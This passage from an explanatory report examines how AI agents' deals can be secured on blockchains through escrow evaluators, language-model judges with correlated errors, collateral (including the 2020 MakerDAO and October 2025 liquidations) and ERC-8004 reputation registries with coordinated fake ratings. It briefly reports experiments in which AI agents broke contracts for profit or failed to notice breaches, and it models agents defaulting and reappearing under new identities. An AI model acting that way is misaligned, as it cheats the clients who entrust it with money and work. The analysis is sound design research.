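The simulations also show that a job can miss its payment deadline even when the approval arrives on time. Payment was due by step 16, and a message to another blockchain could take ten steps. In one run the approval arrived at step 16, while it was still valid, but the contract didn't attempt payment until step 17 and refused it. The evaluator's deadline therefore has to be earlier than the payment deadline by at least the longest delay between approval and payment, plus time for a second attempt.

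To check whether these results depended on the choice of list, Sun and colleagues generated all 364 lists of up to five numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1. They ran each list through 32 combinations of set-up, condition and repair, which gave 11,648 further cases. The list never changed the outcome, so the failures came from the connection between approval and payment. But sorting is about the easiest kind of work to check, and the result doesn't carry over to an evaluator that has to judge an analysis.

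The researchers then ran the actual ERC-8183 contract on a local test blockchain and compared three kinds of evaluator. The provider's job was to compute the hash of a document.

| Evaluator | Bad work paid | Good work paid | Late cases paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can send any verdict | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| Must recompute the hash | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Must recompute the hash, and the provider can start the check | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

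These results show which faults the contract lets through, but not how often real evaluators fail, because the researchers scripted the false approvals, refusals and silences. Recomputing the hash stopped every payment for bad work but did not help a provider whose evaluator never ran the check. Letting the provider start the check also fixed that. The check used 3 to 21 times as much on-chain computation as a plain approval, depending on the document's length, which is a reason to use it only when the evaluator fails to respond.

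Even a correct result does not guarantee payment. In a related test, eight language models each did eight hashing jobs. They computed the right hash in all 64, but only 55 final answers followed the required format. A strict evaluator would have let the other nine jobs expire unpaid. Once the checking program could extract the hash from the surrounding text, it could read all 64.

### Bribery and collusion

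An evaluator controls the whole fee but may earn only a small part of it. Mao and colleagues describe four ways a provider can exploit this: bribing the evaluator, secretly acting as the evaluator under another address, registering many fake evaluators so that clients are likely to pick one, or interfering with the assignment of an evaluator to substitute its own. They rate attacks on escrow by colluding evaluators among the more speculative in their survey because the evidence comes from protocol documents, not known thefts.

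When the provider and evaluator are the same party, the blockchain shows a normal job in which B pays, S submits, and the evaluator approves, even if B received an empty file. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that if good and bad work can leave the same record, nobody can tell from the record whether an approval was wrong. A platform's count of completed jobs is therefore weak evidence of how many clients got what they paid for.

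The evaluator's pay can also bias its verdict. In the sample code, the evaluator earns its share of the fee only if it approves, so with a 5% share of a fee of 100, it gets 5 for approving and nothing for an honest rejection. In the five trial jobs, evaluators were paid for either verdict, which removes this bias and still gives them a reason to answer.

One defence is to make evaluators put up a stake that they lose for a false approval. Sun and colleagues calculate that each stake must exceed *g*/(*tq*), where *g* is the cheat's gain, *t* is the number of approvals the cheat has to buy, and *q* is the chance that a false approval leads to a penalty. If S submits an empty file for a fee of 100, needs one approval, and faces a one-in-four chance that somebody proves the fraud, the evaluator has to stake more than 400. If S needs three approvals, each evaluator has to stake more than 133,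 so the total is the same.

A stake of 400 can also drive away honest evaluators. If an evaluator earns 5 per job and has a 2% chance of losing its stake through a mistaken penalty, its average loss of 8 exceeds its fee, so it should refuse the work. The problem is worse when the job is to produce an analysis, because it may be impossible to prove that an approval was dishonest. As *q* approaches zero, no stake is large enough to deter dishonest approvals. If evaluators lose money for false approvals but never for false rejections, they will reject whenever they are unsure, at S's expense.

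The other common defence is to draw the evaluator at random from a pool of staked candidates. A contributor to the forum thread argued that this stops B from choosing itself and makes it harder for S to judge its own work. The contract can check that two addresses differ, but not whether one party controls both. Suppose S secretly runs 10 of 100 equally likely evaluators. It could submit empty files and collect the fee of 100 on about one job in ten, for an average of 10 per job. That is less than the 40 it earns from honest work, but empty files cost nothing and S can submit thousands of them. A small deposit that S loses on rejection would make this unprofitable, as long as honest evaluators rarely reject good work.

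Choosing evaluators at random also requires a large pool. In the May trial, two firms took turns as provider and evaluator, so each judged the other's work. They also had little to lose, because the developer had given them their staking tokens. This was fine for a test with play money, but a real market that starts with a handful of evaluators would have the same weakness.

### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

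Even honest evaluators can make mistakes, and many evaluators will be language models. Arc Job & Board, a marketplace on a test network, uses a single model, Google's Gemini, to review the work before its evaluator releases the escrow.

Sun and colleagues had 14 models judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. 48 answers deserved approval according to the human ratings, and 72 did not. The results for the Qwen model family show a trade-off. The last column applies each model's approval rate for good answers to S's job, with a fee of 100 and a cost of 60.

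| Evaluator | Bad answers approved | Good answers approved | S's expected gain from good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 of 72 | 44 of 48 | +32 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 | 31 of 48 | +5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 of 72 | 29 of 48 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 of 72 | 23 of 48 | −12 |

The strictest model protects clients best, but a careful provider should refuse to work under it. These numbers would probably be better for a contract with clear terms, since helpfulness is vague and many of the answers were borderline. Larger models may also do better.

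Some models did not always give a verdict. GLM-5.3 produced no usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers, in 38 cases because it reached its output limit before finishing. On ERC-8183, an evaluator that reached its limit this way would submit no verdict, and the provider would go unpaid because of a setting it could not see.

One possible remedy is to have several models vote. In the forum thread, the developer of one such service claimed that requiring three or more models to agree made cheating exponentially harder. This would be true if the models made independent mistakes. For example, nine independent evaluators that are each wrong 20% of the time would produce a wrong majority in about 2% of cases.

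However, models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most between models that come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are accurate. Using models from different developers helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors across developers, and even between language models and a different kind of model built to make decisions.

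Sun and colleagues calculate how much a committee loses this way. If *n* evaluators have the same error rate and any two have errors with correlation *ρ*, their average vote varies as much as that of about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent evaluators. At a correlation of 0.5, nine evaluators are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than 2.

Suppose the nine evaluators share one opinion in half of all cases, and that opinion is wrong 20% of the time. In the other half, they judge independently. The shared opinion makes the majority wrong in 10% of all cases, and independent errors bring the total to about 11%. Adding evaluators can reduce the extra 1% but not the 10%. A provider that finds a phrase or format that fools the evaluators through their shared opinion can use it on every job. A larger stake won't help, because the evaluators are not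 taking bribes.

The experiment with the 120 answers is consistent with this. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 bad answers. When Google's Gemma 4 E4B also had to approve, 17 of them still passed, and the other two failed only because Gemma gave no usable vote. This may be partly because Gemma is lenient in general, which the test cannot separate from shared error. Majority votes among the smaller models did no better, typically approving 44 or 45 of the 72 bad answers whether the committee had one member or seven.

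Clients should therefore test a committee on work they already know is bad, and count how often all its members miss the same fault. The number of members or vendors is a poor substitute for that test. An evaluator that uses a different source of information, such as a program that recalculates the totals or a person who knows the business, may add more than five more models reading the same file.

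### Splitting the job

A mechanical check, where one exists, avoids both bribery and shared opinions. ERC-8183 allows a smart contract to be the evaluator, so the contract can run the check. But a check can be too shallow. One CardZero check tests only whether a submission has the fields the client specified, so an analysis with invented numbers would pass if every field were filled in.

A program can check part of B's analysis by confirming that S used all of last year's records and that the totals add up, but somebody has to judge whether the conclusions follow. B and S could split the work into two jobs, one that pays 30 if the work passes the program's check and one that pays 70 if the evaluator approves it. If S is sure to pass the first, it breaks even when 30 + 70*p* equals 60, so it can accept the deal with *p* as low as 0.43 instead of 0.6. But B risks paying 30 for correct totals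 and a worthless conclusion.

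## MakerDAO in 2020 and the liquidations of October 2025: collateral managed by software

Escrow ties up the buyer's money but gives the seller nothing to lose. If B pays S in advance or gives S capital to work with, B will want S to have something at stake too. This is usually collateral, assets that S pledges and loses if it defaults. On blockchains and cryptocurrency exchanges, programs hold the collateral and can sell it within seconds, without a court order.

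### The pledge as a hostage

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compared such pledges to hostages. He argued that they appear mainly where someone has made a specialized investment that is hard to reverse, such as the hours S spends on records that only B can use.

Suppose B pays S the 80 in advance. The work costs S 60, so S gains 20 if it does the work and 80 if it does nothing. If S pledges 60, it gains 20 either way and has no reason to default. But if S defaults anyway, B gets only 60 back. B needs 80 to recover its payment, and 100 to be as well off as if S had delivered. Deterring S therefore takes a smaller pledge than compensating B. As with an evaluator's stake, the pledge needed to deter S is larger if S might escape the penalty, rising to 80 if S loses the pledge in only three out of four defaults.

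Some pledges do only one of the two jobs:

| What backs S's promise | What S loses by defaulting | What B receives |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of S's own cash | 80 | 80 |
| S's own software, worth 80 to S and useless to B | 80 | 0 |
| 80 of S's cash, which a program destroys after a default | 80 | 0 |
| An outsider's guarantee of 80 | 0, unless the outsider can make S repay it | 80 |

A pledge that compensates B also gives B a reason to claim falsely that S defaulted. S can avoid this by pledging something that is useless to B. Otherwise a neutral party or a program has to hold the pledge, and somebody has to decide whether S performed, which brings back all the difficulties with evaluators.

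### How much to pledge

The pledge for the analysis has to be nearly as large as the price. A trade in something with a market price can need much less collateral, provided the final exchange is atomic. Suppose B agrees to buy 100 tokens from X in 25 days at $100 each. If the price falls to $90, B can save $1,000 by defaulting and buying elsewhere, and X loses $1,000 by selling to someone else. B's collateral only has to cover the change in price, not the whole $10,000. X has to pledge a similar amount in case the price rises.

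Suppose the price's daily changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%. The price then falls by more than 2.33 standard deviations, or about 4.7%, on only one day in a hundred, so collateral of 4.7% of the deal's value, about $465, covers 99% of days. If each day's change is independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. Over 25 days it is five times as large, so B has to pledge about 23%, or $2,330, for the same coverage.

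B can pledge less if it pays for losses as they arise. If B hands over each day's loss that evening and restores its collateral to $465, X is exposed to only one more day's change. With hourly checks, the same formula gives a required collateral of just under 1%. Because software can check this often, cryptocurrency exchanges can let customers take positions 100 times as large as their collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives a maximum of 125 times, compared with 10 to 15 times for futures on share indices in Chicago.

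Real markets need more collateral than the formula gives. A market that never closes trades 365 days a year, so collateral that covers 99% of days will fall short on three or four of them, and the formula doesn't limit how far short. Very large moves are also much more common than a normal distribution implies. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, fell 43% on 12 March 2020, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. Collateral of 4.7% would have covered about a ninth of that fall. Bad days also tend to come together, which makes the 25-day figure too low, and the collateral has to cover the time X needs to find another buyer.

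At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up $2,330 for 25 days costs about $8, and locking up $465 costs $1.60. If an agent has little money, the deals it has to forgo can matter more than the interest. With $10,000, B can post collateral for four trades at 23% each or twenty-one at 4.7%. But if it makes all twenty-one, it has almost nothing left for top-ups, and one bad day could make it default on every trade.

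### Auctions with bids near zero

MakerDAO is a lending system on Ethereum. A borrower locks ether in a vault as collateral and receives Dai, a token that is supposed to trade at one dollar. Borrowers don't identify themselves and the system can't sue them, so it relies on the collateral.

Suppose the collateral must always be worth at least 1.5 times the loan. A borrower locks up ether worth $200 and borrows 100 Dai. The price of ether then falls until the collateral is worth $148, and the system auctions it. Bots called keepers bid Dai for the ether. If they compete, about $100 worth of ether is enough to repay the loan, and the borrower gets most of the other $48 back.

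MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) describes how this broke down. Cryptocurrencies lost over half their value in 36 hours, and the rush to trade congested Ethereum, where users compete for space on the blockchain by offering higher fees. Consensys reports that the average fee per unit of computation reached 78 gwei (billionths of an ether) on 12 March and 85 on 13 March, compared with about 12 in the days afterwards. Borrowers had an hour to add collateral or repay, but some of their transactions arrived late or failed.

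About 1,200 vaults fell below the limit, which led to 4,447 auctions. Only about four keepers were active. One, run by MakerDAO's own foundation, had technical problems and could not bid for several hours. Another ran out of Dai. The remaining two bid barely above zero and won many auctions because nobody outbid them.

Keepers ran short of Dai because they had to sell the ether they had won before they could bid again, and the exchanges where they could sell it were also congested. Borrowers wanted Dai at the same time to repay their loans. Its price rose as high as $1.126, which made both bidding and repayment more expensive.

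In the example, a keeper that bids zero gets $148 worth of ether. The borrower keeps the 100 Dai but loses the $48 it should have got back, and the system is short by 100 Dai. MakerDAO puts the total shortfall at about 5.4 million Dai, or about 6.5% of the 83 million Dai that its *Making Maker* (2020) reports were in circulation on 1 April. Glassnode's figure for the shortfall is $4.5 million.

To cover the shortfall, the system created and auctioned more MKR, the token whose holders vote on MakerDAO's rules. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, about 253 Dai each. The new tokens diluted the existing ones, so MKR holders paid for most of the failure, which gives them a reason to set the rules carefully. But The Defiant reported at the time that the price of MKR was also falling, and a system that covers its losses by selling its own token raises less when people doubt it.

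MakerDAO found too little evidence to say whether the zero bids were part of an attack. They may not have been, since a bot that expects no competition has no reason to bid more. MKR holders voted to change the auction rules to suit the blockchain's capacity, and began accepting the dollar token USDC as collateral. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, found that MakerDAO's forced sales worked well most of the time but had difficulties under stress, a serious limitation because that is when lenders need them to work.

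### October 2025: taking from winners to cover losers

In October 2025 a larger crash hit perpetual futures, which are contracts that never expire and whose value follows the price of an asset such as bitcoin. When the price rises, traders with long positions gain what traders with short positions lose, and the reverse happens when it falls. The exchange can therefore pay the winners in full only if the losers have pledged enough collateral.

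Chitra gives the example of a trader who pledges $1,000 as collateral for a $10,000 long position. A 10% fall in price would use up the collateral, so the exchange plans to liquidate (close) the position after a 9% fall. If the price drops 12% in one jump, the trader has lost $1,200 and the exchange is short by $200.

On the afternoon of 10 October, after American stock markets had closed, Donald Trump threatened China with a further 100% tariff. According to *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* (White, 2025), bitcoin fell by at least 10% within minutes, and the median token by about 54%. Exchanges liquidated positions worth more than $19 billion. *How a Harvard grad helped make Hyperliquid the biggest new player* (Weiss and Schwartz, 2026) puts the liquidations at over $10 billion on the exchange Hyperliquid, $4.6 billion on Bybit and $2.4 billion on Binance. These figures are the sizes of the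 positions, and traders lost much less. Chitra's trader would add $10,000 to such a total, even though it pledged only $1,000.

Exchanges keep insurance funds for losses that collateral doesn't cover. White reports that Binance's fund shrank by about $188 million that day. When the fund isn't enough, an exchange uses automatic deleveraging, which closes profitable positions on the other side of the market.

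Suppose Chitra's trader bought 100 units at $100, and another trader, W, sold 100 units short at the same price. The market is now at $88. W would gain $1,200 by closing its position at that price, but Chitra's trader has only $1,000 in collateral. The exchange therefore closes both positions at $90, the price at which that collateral runs out. W gains $1,000, and the exchange has no shortfall.

Most exchanges choose which winning positions to close by multiplying each one's percentage profit by its leverage (position size relative to collateral). They start with the highest score and usually close that whole position before moving to the next. In *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what happened on Hyperliquid from its public records. Between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC, Hyperliquid liquidated about $2.1 billion in positions and went through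 about 16 rounds of automatic deleveraging. They estimate that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more profit from winners than it needed to, and that the best alternative rule would have reduced the excess to about $3 million.

That comparison assumes prices would have moved the same way under every rule and leaves out how traders would have reacted. Hyperliquid's co-founder Jeff Yan dismissed Chitra's criticism, but Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report* notes that he did not directly answer the claim of inefficiency.

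Whether the winners lost anything is also debatable. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of Hyperliquid's records which found that the exchange closed short positions near the bottom of the market. If the price recovers to $95, W is better off with the $1,000 it received than with the $500 it would have had by holding on. But results differed from trader to trader, and W would have missed large gains if the price had kept falling.

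W may also have held the short position as protection. If W owned 100 tokens and had sold 100 short, it was safe whichever way the price moved. When the exchange closes the short position, W still owns the tokens, and a further fall from $90 to $70 costs it $2,000. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that some of the best-hedged traders lost their protection this way. W can open a new short position, but only at the current price and if somebody will take the other side. By closing the old position, the exchange passes this replacement-cost risk to W when a new position is hardest to get.

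There is still a good case for such a rule. If an exchange is short of money and nobody knows who will bear the loss, every customer has a reason to withdraw first. Chitra and colleagues call automatic deleveraging a "commitment device" because the exchange publishes the rule beforehand and allocates losses immediately. Chitra also warns that traders may take bigger risks if they know winners will cover their losses. Campbell and colleagues propose reducing the most leveraged positions first, and only until their leverage matches that of the next most leveraged positions. In their simulations of October's events, this lowered the exchange's expected future losses.

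### Why collateral failed when it was needed

In both crashes, the collateral lost value when borrowers were most likely to default. A loan backed by ether becomes riskier when the price of ether falls. White describes traders who had borrowed against bitcoin to buy more bitcoin, so a fall in its price reduced the value of both their investment and their collateral. An agent that pledges a marketplace's own token to do business there creates the same problem, because the token may collapse along with the marketplace. Cash or a dollar token is usually safer but earns less.

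Forced sales also push prices down, which leads to further forced sales. If every dollar of forced sales lowers the price enough to cause another *k* dollars of them, one dollar of initial sales leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.09, the total is about $1.10. FTI Consulting reports that on some exchanges the volume of bitcoin orders near the market price shrank by more than 90%. If the same sale then moves the price ten times as far, *k* rises to 0.9 and the total to $10. The total can therefore be large even when *k* is below 1. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) characterizes the process as subcritical, which means that *k* stays below 1 and the sales eventually die out on their own.

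Programs that sell collateral also depend on price feeds, which can be wrong. During October's crash, the dollar token USDe fell below $0.66 on Binance (The Block, 2025) but stayed much closer to $1 elsewhere. Binance valued collateral at the price on its own market. A trader who had pledged 1,000 USDe for a position that required $700 of collateral would have lost the position, even though the tokens were worth nearly $1,000 on other exchanges.

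Binance denies that this caused the crash. According to its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, the market reached its low at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC, and the severe fall in USDe and two other tokens began only after 21:36. If those times are right, the faulty prices came too late to start the crash, but they still led to liquidations that should not have happened. Binance paid the affected customers about $283 million. It also acknowledged "technical issues" and later offered another $300 million to users and $100 million in loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

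A bad price can trigger liquidations even without a crash. On 27 July 2026, the price feed for a Hyperliquid contract on shares of the chipmaker SK Hynix dropped from $1,131.40 to $890.14 in one minute, according to Allium Research's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* (2026), which attributes the drop to a technical anomaly. The brokerage Longport cites an analysis that found 960 accounts had positions worth $57.4 million liquidated and lost about $17.3 million.

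Ignoring sudden price changes is also risky. *When the Peg Breaks* (2026) compares two cases. In March 2023, USDC fell to about $0.88. The lending system Aave followed the market price, so borrowers who had pledged USDC lost their collateral at a depressed price, but lenders had only about $300,000 in bad debt. When the dollar-pegged token USR collapsed in March 2026, price feeds still listed it at a dollar. No borrower faced a forced sale, but depositors lost $8.55 million.

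Comparing prices from several markets, as FTI Consulting recommends, would help with a fault that affects only one of them. Waiting a few minutes to confirm a suspicious price would help with brief errors. But if the price really has fallen, the wait exposes the lender to further losses, so borrowers have to pledge more collateral. Traders who want to pledge only 1% therefore can't be given time to dispute a price.

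### Collateral for agents

If S defaults, the program can pay B from the collateral whether S cheated, crashed or never had the means to do the work. The payment doesn't depend on S's goals or how its language model reasons. Collateral also works for an agent that is about to shut down and so cannot be deterred by the risk to its reputation.

Deterrence is less certain. The ContractSim agents broke their contracts mainly for profit, so they might well have kept them if a breach had cost them more than they gained. Sajja and colleagues did not test this, and an agent can take a pledge into account only if somebody tells it about the pledge. A pledge also does little to deter an agent that doesn't notice it is breaking a commitment, as was common in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. The pledge may still influence the operator, who usually owns the collateral and can test the agent beforehand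 or choose a better agent.

Agents that pledge collateral for trades also have to stay online to top it up. A person who falls asleep can miss a top-up too, but many agents may depend on the same AI provider and go offline together. An outage could make borrowers' agents miss their deadlines, and if it also stopped keepers' agents, the auctions would lose their bidders, as they did in March 2020. *AIDA* (2026) found fewer liquidations on blockchains during outages of AI services. This is only weak evidence that liquidation bots already depend on those services, since the number of liquidations also depends on price movements.

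The biggest obstacle for small agents is that they may have too little to pledge. An honest S with only 30 can't put up the 60 that would make B's advance payment safe. A dishonest seller with plenty of money can put up the 60, but will still cheat whenever it can gain more than it has pledged. Combining a smaller stake with a reputation may let in some of the honest agents that are too poor to post full collateral.

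The problem is worse when B entrusts S with capital, because S then needs collateral of equal value. If S trades B's $10,000 for a month, it might earn a fee of $100. Locking up $10,000 of its own at 5% a year would cost it about $42, or two fifths of that fee. An agent with $10,000 to spare could trade with that money instead of locking it up.

S can pledge much less collateral if it never takes possession of the capital. A smart contract could hold the $10,000, let S trade with it but not withdraw it, and sell everything if the value falls by 5%. S would then pledge perhaps $1,000, enough to cover that $500 loss and some more in case the price drops too fast for the contract to sell in time. But the contract would also have to control the prices at which S trades. Otherwise S could spend the full $10,000 on worthless tokens from a second account of its own.

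Someone other than S can also provide the security. An outside backer could guarantee S's performance for a fee, and clearinghouses require members to pay into a shared fund that covers losses beyond a defaulting member's collateral. Either arrangement can compensate B even if S has no money. But S then has less to lose by defaulting, so the backer has to find another way to deter it from doing so.

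## ERC-8004: reputation for agents that can change identity

Reputation can deter an agent from defaulting without anyone locking up money, so it can work even for agents with nothing to pledge. If buyers choose sellers by their records, a seller that defaults loses future business.

When B pays the 80 in advance, S gains an extra 60 by defaulting. If each honest job leads to another with probability 0.9, S's future business is worth 180, so S does the work. But if S usually does one job at a time and four buyers pay it in advance on the same day, defaulting on all four gains S an extra 240, and S is better off cheating. None of the four buyers can see the danger unless S's outstanding jobs are public.

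The calculation also assumes that S loses the whole 180. If S can return under a new name, it loses only the difference between what it would have earned under the old name and what it will earn under the new one. Reputation deters S from defaulting only if the gain from defaulting is less than the discounted value of the lost business plus the cost of starting again. For example, if a new name costs 1 and buyers treat it like the old one, S can gain 60 by defaulting and lose only 1.

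### What the three registries record

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for publishing agents' identities and records on a blockchain, where any other agent can read them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the system went live in January 2026. Singh (2026) reports in *What is ERC-8004?* that the system now runs on more than twenty networks, though the standard is still a draft.

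| Registry | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which blockchain address owns the agent's entry, and how to reach the agent | Who the operator is, and whether the agent works |
| Reputation | That some address gave the agent a rating | Whether the reviewer was ever a customer |
| Validation | That a chosen validator gave a piece of work a score | Whether the validator was competent and honest |

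In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an identity is a token that links to a file describing the agent. The owner can transfer the token and edit the file. *ERC-8004* states that it cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and an optional link to evidence, such as proof of an x402 payment. The contract rejects ratings from the agent's owner and anyone the owner has authorized to manage it, but accepts them from any other address. An earlier draft required the agent to authorize each reviewer in advance. That would have stopped strangers from rating the agent, but the agent could have withheld authorization from a customer it meant to cheat.

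For validation, the agent asks a validator to check its work, for instance by running the job again. Under the draft, the agent's side picks the validator. ERC-8183 has the opposite problem, because the client picks the evaluator. The problem with validators is theoretical so far because, according to Singh, the developers withdrew the validation registry for rework and left it out of the official deployment.

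### Why a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller whose reputation has two parts. Level is how good the seller's ratings are, and maturity is how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business the seller attracts. In the numerical examples, business is the square root of their product, so a seller with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 gets 30% of the maximum, while one with 0.9 for both gets 90%.

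In each period the seller either works honestly or defaults. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the business it handles and chooses how much effort to put in. More effort costs money now but improves later ratings. If it defaults, it takes a share of the money clients have entrusted to it, then pays a restart cost and begins again with almost no reputation. The market may also require the seller to post a stake in proportion to its business and forfeit that stake if it defaults.

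A better reputation brings a seller more business, which raises both the fees it can expect if it stays honest and the amount it could take by cheating on any given day. Which grows faster depends on the fee, the share the seller can take, and how much it values future income.

Suppose the maximum business is $10,000 a month. Using values from the examples by Gatta and colleagues, the fee is 6%, a defaulting seller can take 70%, and restarting costs $500. A new identity attracts $100 of business a month, and the seller values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. Their formula for reputations that change very slowly then gives these values:

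| | Seller handling $2,000 a month | Seller handling $10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fees, now and in future | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| Taken in one default | $1,400 | $7,000 |
| Cost of restarting | −$500 | −$500 |
| Later fees under the new identity | $54 | $54 |
| Total from defaulting | $954 | $6,554 |

The smaller seller stays honest and the larger one defaults. Honesty and default are equally good for a seller at about $4,460 a month. A buyer that picked the seller with the best record would pick one with a reason to cheat.

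If the larger seller is more patient and values next month's dollar at 95 cents, the fees it would earn by staying honest are worth $12,000, and it has no reason to default. With these fees, reputation alone is enough to prevent default once the seller values next month's dollar at more than about 91 cents. That is plausible for an established firm, but much less so for an agent whose operator may shut it down next week.

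Capital is a harder case. In the earlier example, S earned 100 for handling B's 10,000 for a month and could steal the full 10,000. Even if the work cost S nothing, a steady flow of such fees would be worth more to S than a single theft only if S valued a dollar received next month at more than 99 cents today.

A stake can make up the difference. Suppose the larger seller has to stake 10% of its business, or $1,000, and locking up that money costs it 3% a month. Its honest income is then worth $5,700, while defaulting brings about $5,550. A stake of only a seventh of what the seller could take is enough because defaulting also means losing fees and paying the restart cost.

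Gatta and colleagues also find that, among sellers that stay honest, a larger stake never increases effort and may reduce it, because it makes extra business less profitable and good ratings less valuable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents default. Effort also tends to rise with maturity and to fall as the rating level rises, because a seller near the top has little left to gain.

These results are all theoretical. The model assumes that ratings are honest reports of quality and that the seller carefully calculates its future gains and losses. It also charges the restart cost after every default, but a seller that plans to take the money and leave for good would never pay that cost, so it is harder to deter than the table suggests.

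### How reliable the ratings are

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether ERC-8004 ratings are meaningful. They collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from launch until 13 May 2026. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

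| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings that cite neither a payment nor a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

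On each of the three chains, at most 0.6% of ratings cited a payment, and the contract does not check the citation. Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so the researchers looked for payments themselves. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of transfer x402 uses.

The standard's summary function takes a plain average, and the contract allows almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this but would not stop averages from being inflated, because the median agent would need only one more rating of 100 to lift its average above 90. Averages are also meaningless when reviewers use different scales, and some had entered an agent's revenue in dollars in the field that others used for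 marks out of 100.

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's address got its first money and flagged those that shared a source. This evidence is indirect, and the flagged shares may be too high, because a company that pays the start-up costs of many independent users would leave the same trail. However, the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which looks more like a script than like customers. It isn't clear that all the flagged reviewers meant to raise agents' scores. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised its average by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on these scores.

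Xiong and colleagues propose some straightforward repairs, such as using the median rating instead of the average and limiting how much one reviewer can count (one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times). They would also require each rating to refer to a real payment or task. That would remove most of today's ratings, but S could still make a thousand one-cent purchases from its own service and get the money back. Posting a thousand glowing reviews on Base would cost about $2.70. Weighting reviews by the amount paid has the same weakness, unless each payment carries a charge that S can't recover.

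B can protect itself better by counting only ratings from reviewers it already has reason to trust. The summary function lets the caller specify whose ratings to include. But a new agent may not know any reviewers.

### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, when online auctions and forums were new. In their model, members of a large population play a prisoner's dilemma in new random pairs each round. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player can take a new name at any time for free. Each round, some players leave and new ones replace them.

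If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except recent cheaters, and almost nobody would cheat. When players can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new name and look like an honest newcomer. The usual response is to distrust all newcomers. In the model, newcomers have to "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players are allowed to cheat them some of the time. A player with a good name then keeps it, because changing it would mean being treated as a newcomer again.

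This works, but it also penalizes honest newcomers. If a fraction *α* of players leaves in each round, the population loses *α*/(2 − *α*) of the gains from full cooperation. When a tenth leave each round, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better if the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. For example, distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would help little, because in a large population somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round.

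The loss grows with turnover, which is a problem for agents that operators start and stop at will. Suppose buyers make new sellers deliver before payment and pay them 65 instead of 80 for their first four jobs. S then loses 60 in total each time it starts again under a new identity, which cancels its extra gain from one default. But an honest new seller also loses 60, and an agent built for three jobs never reaches the full price. New sellers must also trust buyers to pay after delivery.

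An entry fee of 60 would have a similar effect and let buyers trust newcomers immediately. Friedman and Resnick point out that any single fee shuts out players with little money or little to gain, and may still be too low to deter the rich.

### One name per operator

Their preferred solution is to let people prove that they can't start again under a new name. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them at most one certified name per market. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Others learn that the holder has no second certified name in that market, but not who the holder is. They treat anyone without a certified name as a suspected cheat. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without dues.

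For agents, the limit has to apply to operators, because an operator can make as many agents as it likes. Xiong and colleagues likewise recommend limiting the influence of each party behind the addresses. If all twenty copies of an agent trade under their operator's name, a default by any of them damages the reputation they share, so the operator has a reason to test them before they trade.

The check depends on the evidence the intermediary uses. An operator that can register a new company for each name can still escape its record, so the intermediary has to identify the people who control the companies. A blind signature hides the operator even from the intermediary, so a cheated buyer has nobody to sue. The intermediary could instead keep the operator's name and disclose it after a proven default. That would allow a lawsuit, but operators would have to trust the intermediary with information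 that competitors might want.

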